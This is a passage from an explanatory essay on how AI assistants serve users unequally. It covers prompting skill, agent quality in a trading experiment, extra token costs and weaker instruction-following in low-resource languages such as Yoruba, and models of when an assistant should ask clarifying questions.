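Many people don't tell an assistant how to behave, even in longer conversations. For *The AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) looked for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each, from one week in January 2026. Users refined their requests in 86% of the conversations but told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them in only 30%. When Claude was producing something like a document or code, users gave more direction but were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing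 context. Someone can therefore describe a letter carefully and still not check the draft, although some users may have checked outside the chat.

In another Anthropic study, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt and each answer. They averaged the estimates by place and found a correlation between prompts and answers of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 49 American states and Washington, D.C. (Wyoming was left out). A correlation of 1 would mean the two averages rose together in a straight line. The researchers took this as a sign that how people prompt Claude determines how effective it can be.

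The same figures would appear if Claude were adapting well to its readers. Someone who asks about a rash in plain words probably wants a plain answer, while a doctor who asks in technical language can use a technical one. Reading level also varies with subject. Software requests and their answers both needed 13.8 years of schooling to read, while requests about everyday personal matters needed 9.1 years and their answers 9.4. Countries where people ask more about software would therefore score higher on both measures even if skill made no difference.

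Years of schooling measure how hard an answer is to read, not how good it is. The correlation would show a real disadvantage if people who wrote plainly got less accurate or less complete answers to the same question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found such a loss when they gave some models biographies of less educated users, but country averages cannot show one. Those averages are also a poor guide to individuals, because averaging thousands of conversations removes most of the differences between people in the same country.

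*Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) looked more directly at experience, using Claude to judge whether each conversation succeeded. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 points after also controlling for the model, the type of use and the country.

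Practice could explain this, but so could differences in who joins early and who stays. Early users may have been programmers who were already good at giving computers instructions, and people who got poor results may have left. Suppose that 50 new users succeed 75% of the time and another 50 succeed 65% of the time, for an average of 70%. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second remain after six months, they will average 73%, which is 3 points higher than the new users' average, even if nobody has learned anything.

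Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Following the same people from their first week would show whether each person's success rate rose over time. The researchers would still have to account for improvements in Claude over those months, which could make everyone look more skilled.

### Does AI help the least skilled most?

Some studies suggest that AI narrows gaps between people at work. Potts and Sudhof cite two, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond and by Cui and colleagues, in which people with less experience of a job gained more from AI than experts did. But a novice at a job may be better at using AI than an expert is. Even a default letter can be a big improvement for a tenant who has never written a formal complaint, while a solicitor gains little from it. The tenant has then caught up with the solicitor at writing letters, but may still get a worse letter than another tenant who is better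 at instructing the system.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested skill with AI more directly in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023, they gave each of 1,893 people a picture to reproduce with an image generator in at least ten attempts. Some used DALL-E 2 and others used the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. The researchers measured how closely each result matched the target picture, so participants again had a goal that did not depend on taste.

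People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, they got 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people changing how they wrote prompts after seeing what the better model could do. People at every skill level adapted, mostly by trial and error.

Jahani and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model of how skill and technology combine. If θ is the capability of the AI model, *s* is the user's skill and *x* is the effort they put in, the quality of the result is

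Q = 1 − e^(−θ*sx*).

A perfect result scores 1, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. If a unit of effort costs *k*, a user who stops when more effort is no longer worthwhile gets a quality of

Q* = 1 − *k*/(θ*s*).

Suppose *k* is 0.1 and two users have skills of 1 and 0.5. With a model whose capability is 0.4, their results are 0.75 and 0.5. Doubling the capability to 0.8 raises these to 0.875 and 0.75. This halves the gap between the users and each user's distance from a perfect result, but the less skilled user is still twice as far from perfect. In the experiment, less skilled participants gained more from the better model, which was the main prediction.

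A third group used DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts first, which erased 58% of the improvement from DALL-E 3. GPT-4 typically added detail or rearranged the wording. It saw only the prompt, not the target picture, so its additions could easily move the image away from what the user wanted. A current model would write better prompts, but it would still have to guess any detail the user had left out.

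### A market where Claude wrote the instructions

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the strength of the AI model mattered more than the style of the instructions. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then traded real belongings without further help. The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone, and in the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

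For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large in a market with a median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Buyers who asked for it did not pay less.

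Aggressive sellers were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell an item, and Opus sellers were about 7 points more likely. Neither result was statistically significant, although the evidence for Opus was much stronger. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of instruction style.

The comparison also covers just one aspect of style. Tone affected the results of an online negotiation contest in February 2025, described by MIT Sloan. Many participants wrote prompts for ruthless negotiators, expecting them to do best, but cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones.

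Participants in Project Deal did not need much skill at writing prompts, because Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes and the researchers used the answers to set up the agents. The participants also worked for an AI company, so they were probably more comfortable with the technology than most people. In the car experiment, people had to work out for themselves what an agent needed to know. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with the one from Imas and colleagues, but this difference could explain much of the tension.

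A stronger bargaining agent helps most when the other side has a weaker one, which helps explain why a better model helped in Project Deal but changed little in the car experiment. When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. An upgrade that everyone gets doesn't give anyone this advantage. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and opportunity that come from unequal access to capable agents.

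The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. They rated their deals about as fair as people with stronger agents did, averaging 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a scale whose midpoint, 4, meant fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Some may have liked the items better, but people who can't tell their agent is weak have no reason to switch to a better one or change their instructions.

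### What better models can and can't take over

Better models probably do make clumsy instructions matter less. They can interpret badly worded requests, and the less skilled participants in the image experiment gained the most from the upgrade. A system that asks good questions can also do some of the work of writing a prompt, as Claude did in Project Deal. Skill at finding phrases that happen to work with one model is likely to become much less useful.

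But no model can reliably guess facts that only the user knows. Ruth still has to mention her two phone calls and notice when the draft is too soft. A better model may make the problem harder to notice, because a polished letter gives her less reason to look for it. People also use better models for more ambitious work, which takes more explaining and checking. As models improve, the advantage of fluency could therefore shrink for a simple letter but grow for a long dispute with a landlord.

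None of these experiments used the models of late 2026. The image experiment was in 2023, the newest model in the transcripts Potts and Sudhof studied was GPT-4.1 mini, and Project Deal used models from 2025. The direction of the effect seems fairly clear for tasks that stay the same, but its current size is unknown.

Skill also matters more to people whose preferences are far from the default. Suppose a fluent user's instructions remove 80% of the gap between the default and what they want, and a less fluent user's instructions remove 40%. If both have typical preferences, one unit from the default, the fluent user is left with a gap of 0.2 units and the less fluent user with 0.6, a difference of 0.4. If both have atypical preferences, five units from the default, the remaining gaps are 1 and 3 units, a difference of 2.

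If a better model raised the less fluent user's share from 40% to 60%, those costs would fall to 0.2 units for the typical user and 1 unit for the atypical user. Both would be better off, but the atypical user would still lose five times as much from poor instructions. Moving the default closer to what atypical users want would help them without requiring anyone to write better prompts, although it could move the default further from what someone else wants.

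## What extra does a speaker of a less-served language pay?

Suppose Daniel's first language is Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mainly in Nigeria, and he explains in Yoruba what he wants to say to his landlord. Yoruba is a low-resource language, meaning there is little digital text for training models. Even with the same assistant and the same taste in letters, getting the letter he wants will probably take more computing, more attempts and more checking than it would in English.

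### More tokens for the same sentence

Before a model processes a request, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are pieces that were common in the text its developers used to build it. A common English word usually takes one token, while a word in another language may take several. Companies that rent out models charge by the token, so the same request can cost more in another language. It can also use more of the model's context window, which is the limit on how many tokens the model can take in at once.

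*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) reported that the tokenizer behind ChatGPT and GPT-4 used about 1.6 times as many tokens for a text in Italian as for the same text in English, and 2.6 times as many in Bulgarian. For some languages and tokenizers the ratio reached 15. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o*, the company's next tokenizer cut a short greeting from 145 tokens to 33 in Gujarati and from 116 to 35 in Tamil.

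That tokenizer is still in use in the GPT-5 family, and it still favours English. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, tested it on 120 short texts for people learning to program. Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English, and Yoruba took 2.37 times as many. Dividing the context window by this ratio shows how much content it can really hold:

usable window = nominal window / (tokens in the language / tokens in English).

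The table applies the two ratios to the request "Please write my landlord a polite letter about the heating and ask him to renew the lease", which is assumed to take 20 tokens in English. It uses a price of $2.50 per million tokens and a context window of 128,000 tokens.

| | English | Bengali | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the request | 20 | 31 | 47 |
| Cost of sending it a million times | $50 | $78 | $119 |
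| Copies that fit in the window | 6,400 | 4,100 | 2,700 |

The Yoruba figure is the less reliable one because the Yoruba texts were machine translations that the researchers checked only for obvious faults. It could easily be too low for other kinds of writing. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) ran the same tokenizer on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has official or carefully reviewed versions in hundreds of languages. Yoruba took 3.1 times as many tokens as English, and Amharic took 6.8 times as many.

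Daniel's 27 extra tokens for one letter cost less than a hundredth of a cent, and the provider pays for them if he has a subscription or a free plan. The extra cost becomes noticeable in long conversations, because every turn includes the earlier exchange again. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) simulated this for French, using Google's prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which double once a prompt passes 200,000 tokens. If each turn added the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens, the French conversation reached the higher price at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those points, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as an English one. The simulation did not include storing text that has already been processed, which providers can do to reduce these costs.

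A smaller usable window also leaves less room for what makes an assistant personal, such as saved instructions, memories and excerpts from old chats. ChatGPT limits saved instructions by characters, not tokens, so that limit is tighter for languages that need more characters to say the same thing. In the news articles Serval used, the French translations were 18% longer than the English originals. At that rate, a free user's 1,500 characters would hold in French what takes about 1,270 characters in English.

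These gaps result from how tokenizers are built, not from the languages themselves. Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, takes 14 times as many tokens as English with a tokenizer from the French company Mistral, but only 2.4 times as many with Google's Gemma 3. Serval also trained a series of small French and English tokenizers, varying only the share of French in their training text. With no French, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. With 25% French, the ratio fell to 1.17. Raising the share to 75% reduced French token counts by only another 2.3% and increased English counts by 3.8%. A modest amount of text in a language seems to remove most of the penalty, at least when the vocabulary covers only two languages.

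Real vocabularies have to serve many more languages, and helping one group of languages can hurt another. Câmara found that a tokenizer built for Portuguese handled 11 of 13 African, Asian and American languages in Latin script more efficiently than any global tokenizer tested. In other scripts, it replaced up to half of the text with a marker for unknown characters. Câmara and Serval both run companies that develop competing technology, so they have a reason to stress the problem. However, anyone can repeat most of their counts with public tokenizers.

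### Instructions fail more often

A larger problem is that the model may not do what the user asks. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) adapted a standard English test of instruction-following to 30 languages. The test's prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as using a word at least ten times or putting the whole answer in quotation marks. Translators corrected machine translations of the prompts. Language models then replaced foreign references with local ones, so Thanksgiving could become Diwali, and people reviewed the results. The table shows the percentage of instructions and prompts that three models handled correctly, averaged over strict and lenient scoring.

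| Model | English | Spanish | Swahili | Nepali | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.3 | 87.0 | 81.3 | 80.2 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 84.2 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 84.6 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 37.5 |

Zeng and colleagues report a gap of 25 to 35 points between high-resource and low-resource languages. For the two strongest models, the gap was that large for Yoruba, but Swahili and Nepali came within about seven points of Spanish, so a user can't tell from the label "low-resource" how well a system will work. Llama was about as good as GPT-4o in Spanish but 22 points worse in Yoruba, which is a problem for Yoruba speakers who rely on free models that run offline.

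These models are from 2024, and current ones probably do better. But even a moderate gap widens when a request contains several instructions. Suppose Daniel wants his letter to be long, to be deferential and to mention the lease. If the model follows each instruction 90% of the time, it gets all three right in 73% of attempts. At 70%, it gets all three right in only 34%, so he would need about three attempts on average instead of 1.4. He would also have to read each draft closely enough to notice what was missing.

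### Personalization is weaker too

*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026) compared how well 16 open models adapted social media posts to a readership, such as city dwellers or European conservatives, and to a platform, such as Telegram. The models wrote 17,280 posts in ten languages, and three other models scored how well each post fitted its target, from 0 to 3. English averaged 1.52, German 0.99 and Estonian, the lowest, 0.60. Each of the 16 models scored higher in English than its own average.

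The gap between English and Estonian depended heavily on the model. Gemma 3 27B scored 2.50 in English and 1.91 in Estonian, while Mistral Nemo scored 2.31 and 0.32. Somebody who tried both models in English would see little difference, but only Gemma would be of much use in Estonian.

Part of the gap has little to do with personalization. About a third of the Estonian posts contained stray or garbled text, and about a fifth were not properly in Estonian. A model that can't write a clean paragraph in a language can't adapt one to its reader. The judges may also have been less reliable outside English. The posts were for broad groups and dealt with disinformation, which half the prompts asked the models to support and half to oppose. The scores are therefore only indirect evidence of how well a model would learn what Daniel likes.

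Many people also use more than one language, and single-language tests leave out the question of which one the assistant should answer in. A Korean engineer may want explanations in Korean with the technical terms left in English. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, built a test of this called PULSE. It gives each model an invented earlier conversation that hints at how well the user knows each language, for example by showing them struggle with idioms, followed by a new question that mixes Korean and English. If the user's second language is limited or merely workable, the answer passes when it is mainly in their first language. If the user is at native level in both, the answer should follow the main language of the question.

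Two open models, EXAONE 3.5 and Qwen 3.5, passed about 64% and 65% of the time. That sounds like partial success, but a model could do as well without considering the user at all. Suppose it always answers in the main language of the question. It passes every time for users at native level, who make up a third of the test. For the others it passes half the time, whenever the question happens to be mainly in their first language. The total is

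1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3,

or about 67%. Jang and colleagues found that the two models were indeed mostly copying the question's language. For English speakers with limited Korean who asked a general question mainly in Korean, EXAONE gave a suitable answer only 2% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer model, passed 63% of the time when it had to work out the user's background from the conversation, and 78% when it was given the user's profile and the rule for choosing a language. So most bilingual users would get better results by stating which language they want, though that is one more thing for them to teach the model. Extra training raised the two open models' pass rates to 85% and 87% with unfamiliar users, and some of the improvement carried over to Chinese and English without further training.

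The rule only roughly predicts what people want. When 25 Korean-English bilinguals chose the answers they found suitable for users of different levels, about 71% of their choices matched the rule. A system trained to follow it perfectly would still annoy a bilingual user who likes to practise their weaker language.

### When the system mishears

Speaking can help people who find typing difficult or who rarely write their first language. But speech recognition tends to make more mistakes with accents and varieties that were rare in the recordings it learned from. The usual measure is the word error rate:

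(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken.

In a 40-word request, a 5% error rate means two mistakes and a 20% rate means eight. If one of the eight turns "don't threaten him" into "threaten him", Daniel could lose his lease over the letter. He can read the transcript and correct it, type the request instead, or imitate an accent that the system recognizes better. Each option takes some of the effort that dictation was supposed to save. If he misses the error, an assistant with memory might also store it as a preference.

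People who speak a widely used language with an unusual accent can face this burden even if the model writes their language perfectly. It adds to the dialect prejudice that a model may show after recognizing their words.

### Do these costs keep people away?

If AI works less well in a language, fewer of that language's speakers may use it. Microsoft researchers Misra, Zamir and colleagues tested this in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), using data on 147 countries and territories. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language was low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. The low-resource-language countries are also poorer on average, so most of the gap could have causes other than language.

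To separate the effect of language, the researchers gave extra weight to the other countries that most resembled the low-resource-language countries in income, electricity supply, internet access and age. They then fitted a regression that predicts the share of AI users from these four factors and from whether the main language is low-resource. Changing only the language label, from low-resource to not low-resource, raised the predicted share in the low-resource-language countries from 10% to 12.1%. The 2.1-point difference is about a fifth of their actual share (95% confidence interval 4% to 38%). Income, infrastructure and age would then account for most of the original 11-point gap.

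The estimate is fragile. Few comparison countries were similar enough to receive much weight, so the weighted sample carried about as much information as 21 equally weighted countries. Three other methods gave gaps between 1.7 and 2.3 points, but for two of them the confidence interval just included zero.

The regression also can't show that people use AI less because it performs poorly in their language. It leaves out factors such as schooling and literacy, which could be lower in the same countries and could reduce AI use in any language. It assigns each country a single main language, so Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource, presumably because French is an official language there, although many of their people speak another language at home. Such misclassification would tend to hide an effect, and other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger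 gaps.

For *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) sampled 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. In Africa and Asia, far more users wrote mainly in English than one would expect from how many people there know it. In Europe and the Americas, the reverse was generally true. African languages hardly appeared.

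People also tended to use AI more in the languages it handled better. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, 15 models averaged about 65% in European and American languages, 58% in Asian ones and 41% in African ones. Most languages in which models scored below about 65% were used with AI less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that level, use rose with the score.

This fits the idea that people switch to English because the system handles their own language badly, but there are other explanations. Schoolwork was the most common use in two-thirds of the countries, and many African and Asian schools teach in English, so some students would have written in English anyway. Some people who know no English may also have given up on the chatbot before having five conversations, the minimum for inclusion in the sample. In that case the study would miss the people who are most disadvantaged.

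### Progress in the languages that have tests

The performance gap between English and other larger languages is closing quickly. Microsoft compares models' scores on an English knowledge test with their average on versions in 14 other languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and the two have moved close together since 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English in 2023, and GPT-4o scored nine points lower in 2024. On a harder test in 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English.

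Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of working-age people using AI grew by 34% in Japan and 43% in South Korea, compared with about 18% worldwide. In South Korea, ChatGPT use surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean.

Better language support is a plausible cause, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. GPT-5 also improved in English, ChatGPT gained a popular image generator earlier in 2025, and new government policies were taking effect in Japan. AI use also grew by 31% in Laos and 25% in Cambodia, whose languages are much less well served, although both started from a low level. Daepp and Slaughter suggest a better test, treating each new model as a natural experiment and checking whether use rises most in places where the model improved support for the local language.

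Japanese and Korean also have a great deal of digital text, wealthy customers and local companies that build their own models. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have none of these. A test in 14 languages is weak evidence about the rest, and even for those 14, an average can hide a low score. If a model scored 92% in 13 languages and 78% in Yoruba, the average would still be 91%.

Larger tests are limited instead by the quality of machine translation. *MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the 61 languages with the most native speakers, which are the first languages of just over 60% of people. GPT-4o translated existing English test items to produce nearly four million items, and people checked samples in 15 of the languages. The questions would be unreliable in a language that GPT-4o could barely write, so the languages where models are probably worst are also the hardest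 to test this way. The researchers also removed items that didn't suit every culture, which made the comparison fairer but left out much of what a local user might ask about.

Without a test, a developer has no score to improve and may not notice when a new model is worse. Progress in Japanese may not carry over to a language with a few thousand speakers and hardly any written text. Misra and colleagues argue that each language needs its own good training data. That may be too strong, since models transfer some of what they learn between related languages, but somebody still has to collect enough text or speech to check whether the transfer worked.

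### What switching to English costs

Daniel can avoid many of these problems by writing in English, which takes fewer tokens and makes the model more likely to follow his instructions. But he then has to do the work of moving between the languages. If it takes him five extra minutes to explain himself, and his time is worth $20 an hour, the switch costs him about $1.67. If the whole exchange would have taken 500 tokens in English, doing it in Yoruba would have added about 685 tokens, worth less than a fifth of a cent at the price in the earlier example. A provider that looked only at its computing bill would see a saving, but Daniel's loss would be roughly a thousand times as large.

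He may also lose precision. In Yoruba he knows exactly how to be respectful without grovelling, but in English he may not be able to tell whether "I would be most obliged" sounds courteous or absurd, and so can't correct it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that some models answered less accurately when a user's biography showed limited English, so visible mistakes might also lower the quality of the answer. Someone who knows no English would need a relative's help to switch, and the relative would then learn about the visa.

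As a compromise, Daniel could write the instructions in English and leave everything else in Yoruba. Han and colleagues note that English instructions often improve models' results on questions in other languages. Typing "be polite" also takes much less English than describing a year of dealings with a landlord. But PULSE showed that models tend to copy the language of the request, so Daniel may also have to say which language he wants the answer in.

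Daepp and Slaughter warn against treating the language gap as a lack of skill among users, because that would imply that more people should learn English to use AI. A developer can improve a tokenizer or a model's Yoruba once for all speakers, but each speaker who switches to English has to make the effort with every request.

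## When should the system ask, and when should it guess?

So far, users have had to explain their preferences without being asked, but an assistant can also ask first. Before writing Ruth's letter, it could ask whether to open with a greeting or go straight to the heating, and her answer would suggest how firm the rest should be. But it can't yet tell Ruth's preferences from Daniel's, so it has to ask him too, even though a soft letter would have suited him anyway.

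*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the trade-off between asking and guessing. In it, the system chooses how much to ask, whereas in the model by Castro and colleagues, users choose how much to tell the system.

### Two groups with opposite tastes

Suppose a letter has *n* yes-or-no features, such as whether it sets a deadline or mentions the law. People belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes on every feature, and the majority group makes up a share α of the population. On each feature, a person has the other group's taste with probability *p*, the noise rate, which is below one half. Ruth, for example, might want a letter that is firm in every respect but one.

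The system knows α and *p* but not which group the user belongs to. It asks about *k* features, gets those right, and guesses the rest. If *B* of its guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

U = *n* − *k* − *B*.

A question therefore burdens the user as much as a wrong feature does. To allow for less burdensome questions, Park and colleagues also use U = *n* − *ck* − *B*, where *c* is the burden of each question. The system can't just ask which group someone is in, because the groups may have no names and people may not want to reveal, say, how much money they have.

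To maximize average utility, the system should infer which group the user more likely belongs to and guess that group's taste on every remaining feature. A question is worth asking if the improvement in those guesses outweighs the user's effort in answering. When *p* is close to one half, an answer about one feature reveals almost nothing about the others, so asking is a waste of time.

Asking can also be worse on average than guessing even when answers are perfectly informative. If *p* is zero, one answer identifies the user's group and the system gets everything right. Without the question, it would get all *n* features wrong for the minority and none wrong for the majority, an average of *n*(1 − α) mistakes per person. With ten features and a 10% minority, that average is one mistake, which is as bad as having to answer the question. With six features it is 0.6, so a system designed to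 do best on average asks nothing and gives every minority user a completely wrong letter. With 30 features it is three, so the system should ask.

### One question about a ten-feature letter

In an example with ten features, 90% of users like soft letters and the noise rate is 0.05. If the system asks nothing, it writes a soft letter for everyone. Majority users then get an average of 0.5 wrong features (10 × 0.05), and minority users get 9.5 (10 × 0.95).

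Now suppose the system asks about one feature. Out of 100 people, 14 give the firm answer: 9.5 from the minority and 4.5 from the majority, on average. A firm answer therefore makes the minority about twice as likely, and the system switches to a firm letter. In either group, 95% of people give their group's usual answer and then get 0.45 of the other nine features wrong. The remaining 5% give the other group's answer and get 8.55 wrong. The average for both groups is

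0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 8.55 = 0.855.

The same method gives the results for two and three questions.

| Questions | Wrong features, majority | Wrong features, minority | Average | Average gain from the last question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 1.4 | – |
| 1 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.418 | 1.102 | 0.486 | 0.369 |
| 3 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.091 |

The first question makes each majority user 0.355 features worse off and each minority user 8.645 features better off, not counting the cost of answering. The average gain is 0.545, so asking a single question raises average utility only if its mean cost is below 0.545. The cost in the original model is 1, so the system doesn't ask.

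The first question makes majority users worse off even if answering takes no effort, because one in 20 of them gives an untypical answer and gets a firm letter. A second question fixes this but slightly hurts the minority, because the system follows the larger group's preference when someone gives one soft answer and one firm one. A designer who stopped at two questions because the average looked good would have moved some of the mistakes back to the minority.

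### Giving more weight to people who are badly served

A designer who cares about how utility is distributed needs something other than the average. Park and colleagues use a standard family of welfare functions from economics:

W(*k*) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[Σ U^(1 − γ)],

where Σ adds up all users, E averages over chance, and γ measures inequality aversion, the extra weight given to those who are worst served. At γ = 0, only the average matters. As γ approaches 1, maximizing W becomes the same as maximizing the product of everyone's utilities. As γ grows without limit, only the worst outcome counts. The formula applies to how things actually turn out, so somebody who had good odds but got a terrible letter still counts as badly served.

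Without noise, if the system asks no question, 90% of people have a utility of 10 and 10% have 0. If it asks one question, everyone has 9. The average is 9 in both cases, so the two options score equally at γ = 0, and asking scores higher at any γ above zero.

With some noise, a higher γ can make it worth asking more questions, because each one makes the system less likely to put someone in the wrong group. But Park and colleagues found that as γ keeps rising, the best number of questions eventually falls. With 25 features, two equal groups and a noise rate of 0.1, the best number is 4 at γ = 2, 6 at γ = 5 and 2 at γ = 10.

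A designer who cares more about badly served people ends up asking them less because the system can also avoid the worst outcome by hedging. In the ten-feature example, it could write a letter that is soft in five respects and firm in the other five. That letter would get five features wrong on average for both groups, making it poor for nearly everyone. But it would be wrong in all ten respects for only about one tenant in four million, compared with 6% of tenants for the soft letter.

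Asking a question before hedging doubles the chance of the worst outcome. If everyone gets the same letter, it is wrong on all ten features for only one combination of tastes. With one question there are two possible letters, and each is wrong on all nine remaining features for one combination. Answering a question is as burdensome as getting a wrong feature, so the people with those two combinations are as badly off as someone who gets ten wrong features without being asked. With *k* questions there are 2^*k* such combinations, so a designer who considers only the worst outcome asks no questions.

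This is a good reason not to use a very high γ. Few people who worry about atypical users would want to give everyone a half-wrong letter to protect one person in four million.

The fall also depends on questions being expensive. If every guess is wrong, the user's utility is

*n* − *ck* − (*n* − *k*) = (1 − *c*)*k*.

This value is zero at *c* = 1, no matter how many questions the system asks. At any lower cost, each question raises the value, so even a designer who considers only the worst outcome has a reason to keep asking.

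Park and colleagues tried a lower penalty per question, 0.3, on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. A decision tree chose each question based on the earlier answers. The best number of questions rose from 4 at γ = 0 to 9 at γ = 5 and all 10 at γ = 10, and did not fall after that.

The two higher numbers deserve some scepticism. Everyone likes exactly two kinds under this coding, so a system that asked nothing and guessed "not liked" for all ten would be wrong twice for each person. By the paper's formula, everyone would then have a utility of 8, compared with 7 if the system asked all ten questions. Nine answers also reveal the tenth. The experiment illustrates how the best number of questions can depend on γ, but it is weak evidence that a designer who dislikes inequality should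 ask about nearly everything.

A developer can use the same kind of formula to decide whose preferences to collect for training. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model's guesses about what different people prefer and replace some of those guesses with the people's own answers. Their formula gives extra weight to people whose preferences the data represent badly. They prove that maximizing average accuracy can leave one group very badly represented even when the budget is large enough to represent it well.

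In tests with simulated users, researchers replaced 20% of the guesses, using a setting equivalent to γ = 6 and giving extra weight to a chosen group. This closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average performance between training on guesses alone and training on correct answers alone. But the formula doesn't subtract the effort of answering. In practice, the people whose preferences the model predicts least accurately could get the most questions, and they might not be paid for the work that makes the dataset fairer.

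### When the same question costs some people more

Park and colleagues assume that a question places the same burden on everyone, though they acknowledge that the burden varies. The calculations in the rest of this subsection extend their model to unequal burdens and do not come from their paper.

Go back to the ten-feature letter, and suppose that answering costs a majority user 0.5 and a minority user 1.5. The minority might be writing in a second language, or might have to reveal something private to explain what they want. The mean cost is

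0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.6,

which is more than the average gain of 0.545. A system that maximizes the average therefore doesn't ask. Each minority user would have gained about 7.1 even after paying the higher cost. Each majority user would have lost about 0.86, and there are nine times as many of them.

If the question had cost everyone 0.5, the system would have asked it. Because minority users find it harder to answer, they miss out on a question that would have helped them a great deal. Measuring users' costs more accurately would make this system worse for the people with the highest costs.

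Mild inequality aversion reverses the decision. At γ = 0.5, the designer compares the average square root of utility instead of average utility. If we simplify by using each group's mean utility, that average is about 2.84 without the question and 2.92 with it.

Making the question easier for the minority to answer would also work. Once the burden of answering fell below 0.95 for them, asking would raise the plain average. A developer might translate the question properly or offer two sample openings to choose from. In simulations by Castro and colleagues, making communication easier for the most unusual users was an especially effective way to keep outputs diverse.

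The system could also make the question optional. Suppose that only minority users answer it and everyone else skips it, losing nothing. The majority still gets soft letters with 0.5 wrong features. Answering now reveals that a user is in the minority, so minority users get only 0.45 wrong features and each gain about 7.6, after subtracting the 1.5 they lose by answering. Average utility rises by about 0.76, which is far better than asking everyone. But minority users now bear the whole burden of answering, and their letters fit only about as well as the ones the majority gets without answering.

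An optional question also doesn't help people who don't know their tastes are unusual. If half the minority skipped it, those who skipped it would still get 9.5 wrong features, and the average gain would halve. Park and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks for an itinerary in a city she doesn't know. She can't tell whether she would like what most visitors like, because she doesn't know what there is to see.

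Naming the options in the question can help. Users can answer "Greeting, or straight to the heating?" without knowing what the system would otherwise do, which they would need to know to answer "Do you have any special preferences?" Requiring everyone to answer, a form of active choice, would reach the people who skip optional questions, but the majority would have to spend time on a question they didn't need.

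### Do current systems ask?

AI models mostly guess when a request is vague. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took 250 detailed requests to a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. For example, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to at most 11% of the vaguest requests with a question. Newer models may ask more often.

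Telling a model to ask is a crude remedy, as results for the open model Qwen3.5-27B show. The table gives the percentage of requests for which it asked a question.

| Version | Unclear goal | Unclear goal and missing details | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Told to ask when necessary | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Trained to ask | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

With only the instruction, the model interrupted people about as often when they had already explained everything as when they hadn't. Training taught it to tell the two groups apart. The training method compares several possible questions at each point in a conversation and rewards those that uncover missing information and lead to a better final answer.

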